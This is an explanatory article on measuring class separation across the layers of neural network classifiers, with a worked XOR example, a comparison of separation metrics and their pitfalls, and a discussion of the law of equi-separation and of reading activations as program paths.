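# Class separation across neural network layers, and whether activations can be read as program paths

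## Layers, classes and program paths

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. These labels, such as cat and dog or the ten digits, are called classes. At the input, the classes are usually mixed together. Two photographs of cats can differ in nearly every pixel, while a photograph of a cat and one of a dog on the same sofa can match in most of them, so no simple rule about pixel values separates cats from dogs. The network passes each input through a series of steps called layers. In a well-trained network, a very simple rule can pick the class from the last hidden layer's numbers. Researchers can record the numbers after every layer to track how the classes separate.

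An ordinary computer program also processes its inputs in steps, and a programmer can often explain an answer by listing the branches the program took to reach it. Some researchers describe neural networks the same way, treating the activations as an input's path through a program that nobody wrote by hand. This description is appealing because the path might explain the network's answer. Its accuracy depends a lot on what "path" means, and researchers use the word for different things.

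### Units and layers

The smallest part of a network is a unit. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) define it as a device that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In symbols, z = w·x + b, and the unit's output, f(z), is its activation. Training sets the weights and the bias but doesn't change f, which the designer chooses.

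A very common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into zero. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and a bias of 0.5, z is 0.87, so the unit is on for that input and outputs 0.87. If the bias is −1 and the weights and inputs stay the same, z is −0.63, so the unit is off and outputs 0.

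A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. The vector of their activations is the layer's representation of the input. A layer of two units represents each input as a point on a plane, and a layer of 500 units represents it as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each layer takes the previous layer's representation as its input. The final layer, called the output layer, produces a score for each class, and the layers between it and the input are called hidden layers.

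*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, explains why hidden layers are called "hidden". The training examples specify what the output layer should produce for each input, but not what the other layers should do. Finding out what a hidden layer does therefore requires examining the trained network.

### Why the last hidden layer must separate the classes

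For each class, the output layer computes one weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and the network picks the class with the largest sum. (Many networks then convert the sums into probabilities with a function called softmax, which leaves their order alone.) Take two classes with scores u₁·h + b₁ and u₂·h + b₂, where h is the last hidden representation. The scores tie wherever

(u₁ − u₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0,

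and this equation describes a flat boundary: a line if h has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, a hyperplane beyond that. So if the network labels a set of inputs correctly, flat boundaries already divide their representations by class at the last hidden layer. This property is linear separability. At that layer it follows from the form of the output layer, and nobody needs an experiment to discover it.

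The argument establishes only a weak form of separation. Inputs that the network misclassifies lie on the wrong side of a boundary. The classes may also lie very close together on either side of it, because a correct answer doesn't require a gap of any particular width. The argument doesn't establish anything about the earlier layers, where the classes could separate gradually or stay mixed until near the end.

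Layers need a nonlinear function such as ReLU to make classes easier to separate linearly. Without one, a stack of layers collapses into a single linear step, because weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) cannot improve linear separability on their own. A ReLU can improve it because it folds the space where the unit switches off.

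The standard small example is XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the class is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute this function. If it could, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would be above zero for (0,1) and (1,0), and at or below zero for (0,0) and (1,1). Adding the two conditions for class 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two conditions for class 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the linear model with the least squared error on the four points outputs 0.5 for all of them.

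One hidden layer of two ReLU units solves the problem. The chapter sets out the weights, and Jurafsky and Martin reuse them:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

An output above 0.5 means class 1 and anything else means class 0, so the boundary between the classes is the line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 in the plane of hidden values.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
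| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Program path and program state

Consider a program of five lines with one if-statement:

```
1  read x
2  if x < 0:
3      x = -x
4  x = x + 1
5  print x
```

On the input 3, the test on line 2 fails, the program skips line 3, and it prints 4. The program path is the record of which way each branch went. Here it has one entry, "line 2: no". The program state is what the variables hold at a given moment. In this run, x is 3 after line 1 and 4 after line 4.

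The input 5 follows the same path through different states and ends with x equal to 6. The input −3 takes the other branch at line 2, becomes 3 on line 3, and reaches line 5 with x equal to 4, the same state that the input 3 produced there. So two runs can follow the same path with different states, or reach the same state by different paths.

Tools for analysing software store a program's path separately from the values of its variables. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) review one such method in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*. It runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, so that one run stands for many. For each path, the tool keeps a formula made of the conditions at the branches taken, and a store of what each variable holds. It updates the formula at each branch and the store at each assignment. The inputs that satisfy the formula are those that would follow the path.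 In the five-line program, the path that skips line 3 covers every x of zero or more.

### Two analogies that authors run together

A network has counterparts to both. Activations can represent the values a program holds in memory, as they do in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In this state analogy, a unit's activation of 0.87 is like the value 4 stored in the variable x.

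The path analogy is based instead on whether each unit is on or off. In a plain network, every input passes through the same layers in the same order, but each ReLU unit acts as a small if-statement, replacing z with zero if z is below zero. An input's activation pattern lists the outcome at every unit. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) compare these patterns with a program's execution paths to design tests. Black and colleagues call the pattern a spline code and describe it as a label for a pathway through the layers.

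The pattern holds less information than the activations, because it records a unit at 0.1 and a unit at 90 both as on. Anyone who has the activations can work out the pattern, since a ReLU unit that is off outputs zero, but can't do the reverse exactly. Reading activations as a path therefore discards their magnitudes, and anyone who does this should give some argument that the magnitudes did not matter. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because each pattern imposes linear constraints that confine the possible activations to a small region, as Black and colleagues note. When they clustered inputs by pattern alone, they still found groups with similar meanings.

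Some studies mix the analogies. *PathFinder* (2022) describes a method that records the activations of the training inputs at every layer, sorts them into clusters, and follows each input from one layer's cluster to the next. Its title uses the term "decision pathways", but its text describes the network as a machine that moves between discrete states. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) builds on this method and calls the sequence of clusters a cluster path. A cluster roughly summarizes the values in a layer, so a cluster path is a sequence of coarse states. An input's move from cluster 2 in one layer to cluster 5 in the next may not correspond to any if-statement inside the network, because the clustering algorithm draws the borders between clusters after the network has computed the activations.

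A theorem about ReLU units switching on and off does not apply to clusters, and a good result with clusters is not evidence that individual units act as meaningful branches.

### Meaning in directions

In the main alternative to the path reading, meaning lies in continuous directions, with no branches. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this view. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input, such as "contains a curve" or "is plural", and each feature has its own direction in the space of representations. If one feature is present at strength a₁ and another at strength a₂, the representation is a₁W₁ + a₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the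 vector for "queen".

On this view, the direction represents the meaning and the length something like its intensity. An input can go from faintly to strongly striped without any unit switching on or off, so the activation pattern stays the same while the meaning changes in degree. This view closely resembles the state analogy, with feature directions in place of variables.

Directions also help because many single units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists and to words like "small" and "tired". One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features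 into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, and with every feature present most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network stored extra features in directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like faint activity in others. ReLU can remove much of it by cutting small values to zero. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this generalises from toy networks to real ones.

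Polysemantic units make it hard to read an activation pattern one unit at a time. If a unit is on for both dog noses and metal poles, we can't tell from that unit alone which was in the picture. The combination of active units may still contain that information. In an imaginary example from Black and colleagues, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are on, a later unit can respond to "car", although neither of the two responds only to car wheels.

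The switching that the path reading relies on also creates a problem for the directions view. If a direction carried a fixed meaning, multiplying a layer's whole activation vector by a constant should change only the intensity. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for an image of a cougar, and the network classified it as a cheetah. The direction at that layer had not changed, but units in later layers had crossed their thresholds. They conclude that directions have reliable meanings only within some range of magnitudes, but they do not want to discard directions. The two views coincide among inputs that share an activation pattern, and many directions in the networks they examined kept a single meaning across patterns. The dispute is therefore mainly about how often the switching changes what a direction means, and that probably differs from one network to another.

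### Four claims that need different evidence

The sentence "activations are the path an input takes through a program" can express at least four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The on/off pattern of a network's ReLUs determines its computation exactly. Given the pattern, each ReLU either passes its value through or outputs zero, so only multiplication and addition remain. All inputs that share a pattern form a linear region and go through the same affine map. This provably holds whether the weights are random or trained, so it cannot by itself show that training has produced anything like a sensible program. It also does not tie patterns to classes, because the same affine map can send two inputs in a region to different classes.

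A cluster path has one entry per chosen layer, while a full pattern has one per unit, which can mean many thousands. The shorter description might still predict the class. Kroeger and Bindschaedler test this by giving a second model only the cluster path and counting how often it reproduces the network's output. A high score is informative but needs a baseline, because the last hidden layer has to separate the classes anyway. A path that includes that layer could predict well even if the earlier steps added nothing.

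Prediction also doesn't show that the path causes the output. Suppose the five-line program had an extra line that stored the sign of x in a variable no other line used. That variable would predict the branch at line 2 perfectly, but changing it would not change the branch or the output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler state that cluster paths provide statistical correlation and no causal guarantee. To establish a cause, an experimenter has to change the path inside the network and see whether the output changes with it. This is hard with ReLU units because switching a unit off also sets its value to zero, so the path and the state change together.

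The last claim is that the path gives a reason a person can understand. A list of 100,000 on/off entries could exactly determine the output and cause it without helping a reader understand it. Shorter paths help, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure the burden on the reader by the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts in the chosen layers. Three layers with ten clusters each allow 1,000 paths. But even a short path can mislead if people name its steps wrongly. Someone who looks at the images in a cluster and labels it "blond hair" is guessing what those images share, and the network may have grouped them by background colour.

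## How class separation is measured

A measure of class separation turns the labelled representations at one layer into a number, and computing it at every layer gives a curve. Researchers use many such measures, and whether two classes count as separated depends on the measure. For example, a flat boundary can divide two classes that almost touch, but no flat boundary can divide two classes that form rings, one well inside the other, even if the rings are far apart.

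The XOR network from the previous section is small enough to calculate most of these measures by hand, and they give very different results.

### Linear probes and flat boundaries

The most direct way to measure class separation is to train a linear classifier on a layer's representations and measure its accuracy. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call such a classifier a probe and compare it to a thermometer. A probe has the same form as an output layer, softmax(W·h + b), where h is the layer's representation. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network's own weights. This training problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Accuracy ranges from chance, 10% for ten equally common classes, to 100%.

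Probe accuracy measures how easily the class can be read from a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Accuracy often rises with depth, even though a layer can't add information about the class that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person would notice the lion in time only from the picture.

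Accuracy also doesn't measure the width of the gap between classes. Once a probe's accuracy reaches 100%, it stays there however far later layers push the classes apart. Below 100%, it doesn't show whether one class is being mistaken for another or each is being mistaken for the other.

A 2026 proposal addresses that last point. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, pick a target class A and consider only flat boundaries that keep every sample of A on one side. They then count how many samples of the competing class B any such boundary must let in. If m is the smallest possible count, the directional linear separability measure is

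s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|,

where |A| is the number of samples in A. It equals 1 exactly when a flat boundary separates the classes. Its lower limit is 1 − |B|/|A|, which can be far below zero: for one class against 199 others of the same size, it is −198. Swapping A and B can change the score.

At the input of the XOR network, let A be class 1, the points (0,1) and (1,0). The boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1 includes both points, but also includes (1,1) from class 0. No other boundary separates the classes better, so s is 0.5. At the hidden layer, s is 1.

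The measure is useful mainly for proofs. Wei and colleagues show that an affine map that sends no two points to the same place leaves s unchanged, so any change in s must come from the activation function that follows. For ReLU and two similar but smooth functions, GELU and SiLU, they also give conditions under which the function must raise s by at least a stated amount, even if the classes remain partly mixed. They tested this on small artificial data sets where they could compute s exactly, and s rose by at least the guaranteed amount in all 8,202 cases that satisfied the conditions.

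On real networks the exact minimum is hard to find. Wei and colleagues search for good boundaries and report a lower bound, so a score of 1 proves that the classes are separable, but a lower score may only mean that the search failed. Because all of A must be kept, one mislabelled image deep inside B can also lower the score.

### Scatter around the class means

Another family of measures compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use one such measure, separation fuzziness, to track separation across layers. Let xₖᵢ be the representation of the i-th input in class k, x̄ₖ the mean of that class, x̄ the mean of all inputs, nₖ the size of class k and n the total. Then

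SS_b = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ

SS_w = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

SS_b is the between-class scatter matrix and SS_w is the within-class scatter matrix. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and leaves zero where it is zero. SS_b usually has no ordinary inverse, because K class means vary in at most K − 1 directions and a layer usually has many more dimensions. D is zero or greater, and lower values are supposed to mean better separation. With two classes, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between the class means, both measured along the line joining the two means.

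Here is the whole calculation for the XOR network, with the rows of each matrix separated by semicolons:

```
Input (x1, x2)
  class 0: (0,0), (1,1)      mean (0.5, 0.5)
  class 1: (0,1), (1,0)      mean (0.5, 0.5)
  overall mean (0.5, 0.5)
  SS_b = [0 0; 0 0]          SS_b+ = [0 0; 0 0]
  SS_w = [0.25 0; 0 0.25]
  D = 0

Hidden layer (h1, h2)
  class 0: (0,0), (2,1)      mean (1, 0.5)
  class 1: (1,0), (1,0)      mean (1, 0)
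  overall mean (1, 0.25)
  SS_b = [0 0; 0 0.0625]     SS_b+ = [0 0; 0 16]
  SS_w = [0.5 0.25; 0.25 0.125]
  D = 0.125 * 16 = 2

Output
  class 0: 0, 0              mean 0
  class 1: 1, 1              mean 1
  overall mean 0.5
  SS_b = 0.25                SS_b+ = 4
  SS_w = 0
  D = 0 * 4 = 0
```

D is 0 both at the input, where the classes are fully mixed, and at the output, where they are perfectly separated. Judged by D alone, the hidden layer appears to worsen class separation, although it makes the classes linearly separable.

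The zero at the input is an artefact of the pseudo-inverse. Both classes have the same mean, so SS_b and its pseudo-inverse are zero, which makes the product zero whatever SS_w contains. The value is also unstable. If class 1 shifts sideways by a small distance δ, D becomes 1/δ², so a shift of 0.01 raises D from 0 to 10,000. Class means rarely coincide exactly in real data, but software treats very small values as zero when it computes a pseudo-inverse, so D can be very large or zero depending on the cutoff. Reports of D should therefore include a measure of how far apart the class means are, such as the trace of SS_b.

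D is 2 at the hidden layer for a different reason. The two class means differ only in h2, so D depends only on the spread in h2, where class 0 runs from 0 to 1 and overlaps class 1 at 0. The line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 does separate the classes, but it uses both coordinates.

Research on neural collapse uses almost the same number. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's representations shrink towards their class means late in training and the means spread out evenly. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, adds that the network's answer then matches the class with the nearest mean. The shrinking is usually measured by NC1 = (1/K)·Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), where Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, as in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022). With classes of equal size, these are the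 same matrices as SS_w and SS_b, so NC1 is D/K and has both of its problems. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) still uses NC1 with the pseudo-inverse.

*Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) uses a simpler ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). At the XOR input this is 0.5/0, which is undefined, and I think that is better than a false zero. But the ratio is 10 at the hidden layer, so it is no better at detecting a tilted boundary.

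Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trace the second problem to a missing symmetry. A linear probe does equally well before and after any invertible linear map, because it can undo the map. D doesn't have this property. In their example, a map that only slants the space takes D from 1 to 2. Their alternative, the Variability Collapse Index, replaces the between-class matrix in the inverse with the total covariance Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B:

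VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B).

VCI runs from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning more collapse, and it has been proven to track the smallest squared error a linear probe can reach. The rank is usually set to K − 1, or to the number of units if that is smaller. On the XOR network, VCI is 1 at the input, where a linear classifier cannot separate the classes, and 0 at both later stages, where it can.

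The measures also disagree on real networks. Xu and Liu trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. D and VCI fell during training, while the trace ratio showed no consistent trend. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the spread within classes shrank in the directions that join the class means but kept growing in the other directions. The trace ratio includes that growth and D does not, so D can indicate that the classes are collapsing when the trace ratio gives no clear sign of it.

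### Distances and neighbours

Some measures skip the means and work with distances between individual points. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, propose the generalized discrimination value, or GDV. They first shift and rescale each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then

GDV = (W − B)/√d,

where d is the number of units, W is the mean distance between two members of the same class, averaged over classes, and B is the mean distance between members of different classes, averaged over pairs of classes. Shuffled labels give about 0. In their demonstration, two tight clusters score −0.72 and two heavily overlapping ones −0.14.

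Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation, but this holds only for two classes. The rescaling fixes the overall spread, which limits how far apart many classes can be on average. For K classes of equal size, the mean squared distance between classes can't exceed d·K/(2(K − 1)). With ten classes, GDV therefore can't go below about −0.75, even if every class shrinks to a single point. This makes it risky to compare GDV between tasks with different numbers of classes.

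They prefer GDV to probes because it needs no added classifier, which they think distorts the network. That objection seems weak when the probe leaves the network's weights unchanged. GDV does avoid the choices involved in training a probe, but unlike a probe's results, it is sensitive to linear maps. On artificial data with an average GDV of −0.115, random linear maps changed the score by up to about 0.1 in either direction.

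The silhouette score is a standard measure in cluster analysis. For each point, a is the mean distance to the other points in its class, and b is the mean distance to the points in the nearest other class. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the layer's score is the average over all points, which lies between −1 and 1. Like GDV, it penalises long or curved classes even when no other class is near them.

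A spanning tree handles such shapes better. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, use the Henze-Penrose statistic, which they compute in three steps. They pool the points of two classes, of sizes m and n. They connect all the points with the minimal spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that leaves no point unconnected. Then they count the links S that join points of different classes:

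H = 1 − S(m + n)/(2mn).

H is near 0 when the labels are shuffled and near 1 when the classes are well separated. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and Waagen and colleagues keep the value for each pair instead of only the average. In the raw pixels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every pair already scores between 0.9 and 1. In CIFAR-10, the pairs range from 0.05 to 0.8, with cat and dog among the lowest. H depends only on which points are close, so two concentric rings can score near 1 even though no linear classifier separates them.

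Here are the results for the XOR network:

| Measure | Input | Hidden layer | Output | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Directional separability s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separation fuzziness D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace ratio | undefined | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| VCI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GDV | 0.29 | −0.08 | −1 | −1 |
| Silhouette score | −0.29 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
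| Henze-Penrose H | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 with four points |

D is the only measure that gives the mixed input a perfect score. The measures based on a flat boundary rate the classes as fully separated in the hidden layer. The distance measures rate them roughly between mixed and separated, because the two class 0 points are still farther from each other than from class 1. Both results are valid, since the output layer needs only a boundary, and the distances describe how the points are arranged around it.

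### Topological overlap and exact tests

Topological measures describe the shape of the region where classes meet. Majhi (2026) describes two examples in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*. In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues counted the pieces and holes in each class's region at successive layers. Wagner and colleagues later used a tool called the mixup barcode to measure how two classes entangle. Majhi objects that this work, like most of the measures above, produces curves without a test, so a reader can't tell whether a dip between two layers exceeds chance.

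Majhi's own measure starts with a ball of radius r around every point of two classes. The Euler characteristic then summarises in one number the shape of the region where the balls of one class overlap those of the other. In the plane, this is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Majhi computes it for a range of radii, adds up the absolute values, and divides the total by the average total for randomly shuffled labels. The quotient is about 1 if the classes are no better separated than under random labels, and approaches 0 as they separate.

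The shuffles are also used to test for separation. If the observed total is smaller than nearly all of the shuffled totals, the classes overlap less than expected by chance. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a total at or below the observed one)/(1 + the number of shuffles), so 199 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.005. The test is exact, meaning that its error rate holds for any sample size.

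To compare two layers or two moments in training, Majhi splits the inputs into eight groups and measures the difference in each. If the two don't really differ, each measured difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Comparing the observed differences with all 256 possible combinations of signs shows how unusual they are.

The Euler characteristic is zero when the classes don't overlap, but also when their overlap is a ring, which has one piece and one hole. To catch such cases, Majhi computes the radius at which the classes first touch, which is half the smallest distance between them, and gives no verdict if the classes touch but the curve stays at zero just beyond that radius. This never happened in 52,650 measurements. Pairs with significant results had quotients from 0.05 to 0.9, so a significant result doesn't mean that the classes are fully separated.

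The proposal mostly adds testing, along with a way to measure the joint overlap of three or more classes. As a plain score, it offers little that is new. Majhi ranked pairs of MNIST digits by how easily a classifier confuses them, and the quotient matched that ranking with a correlation of 0.83. Counting how many of each point's five nearest neighbours belong to the other class gave a correlation of 0.86. Shuffled labels can calibrate that count, or most of the other measures here, in the same way.

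### How measurements mislead

A two-class linear probe on a layer of d units has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any labels on d + 1 or fewer inputs, unless the inputs are affinely dependent (three on one line, for example). A probe on 512 units can therefore usually separate 500 images labelled by coin flips. When it does, VCI and the directional measure also give perfect scores. D can falsely indicate separation too. For pure noise and two random classes, it is roughly n/d, where n is the number of inputs, which is small when units greatly outnumber inputs. Alain and Bengio met this problem in the image classifier Inception v3, whose early layers have a few million activations each, and they trained probes on a random subset of them. Two controls are to repeat the measurement with shuffled labels and to score probes on inputs they weren't trained on.

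A probe can also separate the classes itself, leading the experimenter to credit the network with the separation. A probe with one hidden layer would score 100% on the raw XOR inputs, where the best linear probe gets 75%. Keeping the probe linear limits this problem. As a further check, experimenters can use Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks, training the same probe on randomly assigned labels to measure how much it can learn on its own.

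Class separation in a trained network, even when measured with a linear probe, has to be compared with separation in the same layer before training. Alain and Bengio put linear probes in a small MNIST network before any training, and random weights followed by ReLUs were enough to reduce test error from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Majhi found that the average quotient on CIFAR-10 was almost the same in an untrained network (0.744) as in the raw pixels (0.742), yet 34 to 40 of the 45 class pairs passed the separation test in the last hidden layer of untrained networks. A significant separation at some layer therefore isn't evidence that training produced it.

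Measurements on training data overstate how well a network separates classes in new data. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, trained probes at successive layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy on training images reached 100% by layer 18, while accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30. Someone with only the training curve would conclude that improvement ended twelve layers too early. Schilling and colleagues likewise found better GDV scores on training data at every layer. He and Su compute D on training data, so their results describe how a network arranges examples it has already fitted.

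A network can separate its training images by class even when the labels are random. Majhi trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels until it predicted 99.99% of those labels correctly. Since the output layer is linear, the last hidden layer had separated almost all of the training images by meaningless labels. This can be detected with held-out data, since the network scored 9.95% on the true labels of test images, which is chance.

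Scale causes subtler errors. Multiplying all activations by ten leaves D, GDV and H unchanged, but it multiplies every raw distance by ten. Majhi's first version of the paired test used the raw total, which has units of length. Of 12,375 comparisons between successive points in training, 5,633 showed significant changes. All the significant changes in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) were towards more entanglement, but only because the features had spread out. After Majhi divided by the range of radii, 2,707 changes remained significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases. A useful check is to multiply the activations by a constant and see whether the conclusion changes. Rescaling single units is a stricter check, which the silhouette score and H can fail because large units dominate the distances.

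Plots are the least reliable evidence of class separation. A common type, the t-SNE plot, arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Hoyt and Owen point out that the layout is partly random, that adding new points moves all the others, and that the position of a well-separated cluster can depend heavily on the random seed. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen use their visualisation tool, *ChannelExplorer*, to show a point that looks far from its class in the plot although the two are close in the full space. The tool marks clusters computed in the full space on the plot and lets users redraw the plot with a new seed.

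Principal component analysis, which projects points onto the directions of greatest variance, is more predictable because it gives the same picture every time. It can also place held-out points on an existing plot. The projection never increases the distance between points, and Majhi uses this to conclude that if the balls around two classes don't meet in the projection, they don't meet in the full space. Classes that overlap in the projection may still be separate in the full space. In Hoyt and Owen's example, planes, ships, cars and trucks overlapped heavily in a projection fitted to all ten classes but were more clearly separated in one fitted to those four. Neither a gap nor an overlap in a t-SNE plot guarantees the same in the full space, so a gap is a reason to compute one of the measures below.

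| Measure | Question answered | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | How well can a flat boundary predict the class? | Width of the gap; free separability in wide layers |
| Directional separability s | How many competitors must a boundary let in to keep the whole target class? | One stray target sample; hard to compute exactly |
| Separation fuzziness D, NC1 | How large is the scatter within classes along the directions joining their means? | Coinciding means; tilted boundaries |
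| VCI | How well can a linear fit reproduce the labels? | Free separability in wide layers |
| GDV | Are members of a class closer to each other than to other classes? | Long or curved classes; limit depends on number of classes |
| Silhouette score | Is each point closer to its own class than to the nearest other one? | Long or curved classes; scale of single units |
| Henze-Penrose H | Do neighbouring points share a class? | Whether a flat boundary exists |
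| Topological quotient | Do the classes overlap less than shuffled labels would? | Ring-shaped overlap; needs a low-dimensional projection |

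## How separation changes from layer to layer

In 2023, He and Su plotted the logarithm of separation fuzziness D against depth for small image classifiers and got nearly straight lines. They called this pattern the law of equi-separation. It fits some kinds of network much better than others.

### The law of equi-separation

In symbols,

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D₀,

where D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw inputs, D_l is the fuzziness after l layers, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer removes the same fraction of the fuzziness that the earlier layers left.

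He and Su's main experiments were small. They took 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and shrank them to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained plain feedforward networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers for 600 epochs, using three training methods. In all nine combinations of depth and method, the correlation between layer number and log D was between −0.997 and −1. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every 3.5 layers. At that rate, about 2% of the original fuzziness remains at the last hidden layer.

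The pattern appears late in training. Before training, D can even rise with depth. Early in training, the layers nearest the input improve fastest, and the later layers then catch up. The law emerges before neural collapse. In one 20-layer network, the line was nearly straight by epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, but D at the last hidden layer didn't settle until after epoch 400.

The correlations are weaker evidence for the law than they seem, because any steadily falling curve correlates strongly with depth. If eight successive values of log D were 0, −1, −4, −9 and so on down to −49, the last step would be 13 times as large as the first, yet the correlation would still be −0.96. He and Su treat a network with a correlation of −0.971 as not following the law. They also tried five or seven learning rates (step sizes in training) per network and kept the one that fitted the law best,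 so the nine correlations are best cases.

They offer one mathematical reason to care about equal steps. Let r_l = D_l/D_{l−1} be the ratio at layer l, and let R be the product of all the ratios, which is the total reduction. If a disturbance to the weights adds a small ε to every ratio, R changes by about

ε · R · Σ_l (1/r_l).

For a fixed R, this sum is smallest when all the ratios are equal. Two layers with ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 4, while ratios of 0.25 and 1 give 5. Equal steps therefore make the total reduction least sensitive to the disturbance. The argument assumes that the disturbance affects every layer equally, which He and Su consider improbable in practice. They also leave open why training would produce equal steps.

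### Where the law fits less well

The law also held for 32 by 32 images, for up to 5,000 training examples, and for classes of unequal size. But it was weaker outside plain feedforward networks. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, it was only approximate and depended on a balance of depth, filter size and other choices. In residual networks, where each block of layers adds its result to the block's input, it did not hold from layer to layer, but it did hold when He and Su measured D once per block. Even then it was less clear in the deeper ResNet18. Choosing the unit of measurement after seeing which one gives a straight line makes the law easier to satisfy.

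The law was unclear without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a group of inputs. It was also less clear on test images, and it did not appear in the language model BERT, which He and Su had trained further to classify film reviews.

They suggest networks that follow the law do better on new data. As evidence, they trained a 20-layer network in two stages, first with the last ten layers frozen and then with the first ten frozen. This network and a normally trained one both reached 100% accuracy on the training images from CIFAR-10. The normal network followed the law more closely and scored 23.85% on test images, against 19.67% for the other. This is weak evidence because it compares only two networks, and both did badly on a task where random guessing would score 10%.

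Three outside researchers have reproduced the original experiments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published the most relevant recent extension, *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. Their experiments raise doubt about what a straight line in D means. They trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and put a linear probe after each layer. The probes classified the training images almost perfectly from the early layers onwards, but the later layers kept shrinking the scatter within classes relative to the scatter between them. A second network, with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones, behaved in much the same way.

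Linear layers can't make inseparable classes separable, so the last five layers of the second network must have been compressing classes that a flat boundary could already divide. A smooth fall in a scatter measure can therefore include two processes, separating the classes and compressing them, and most of the fall may come after the classes are separable.

### Separating classes that mean nothing

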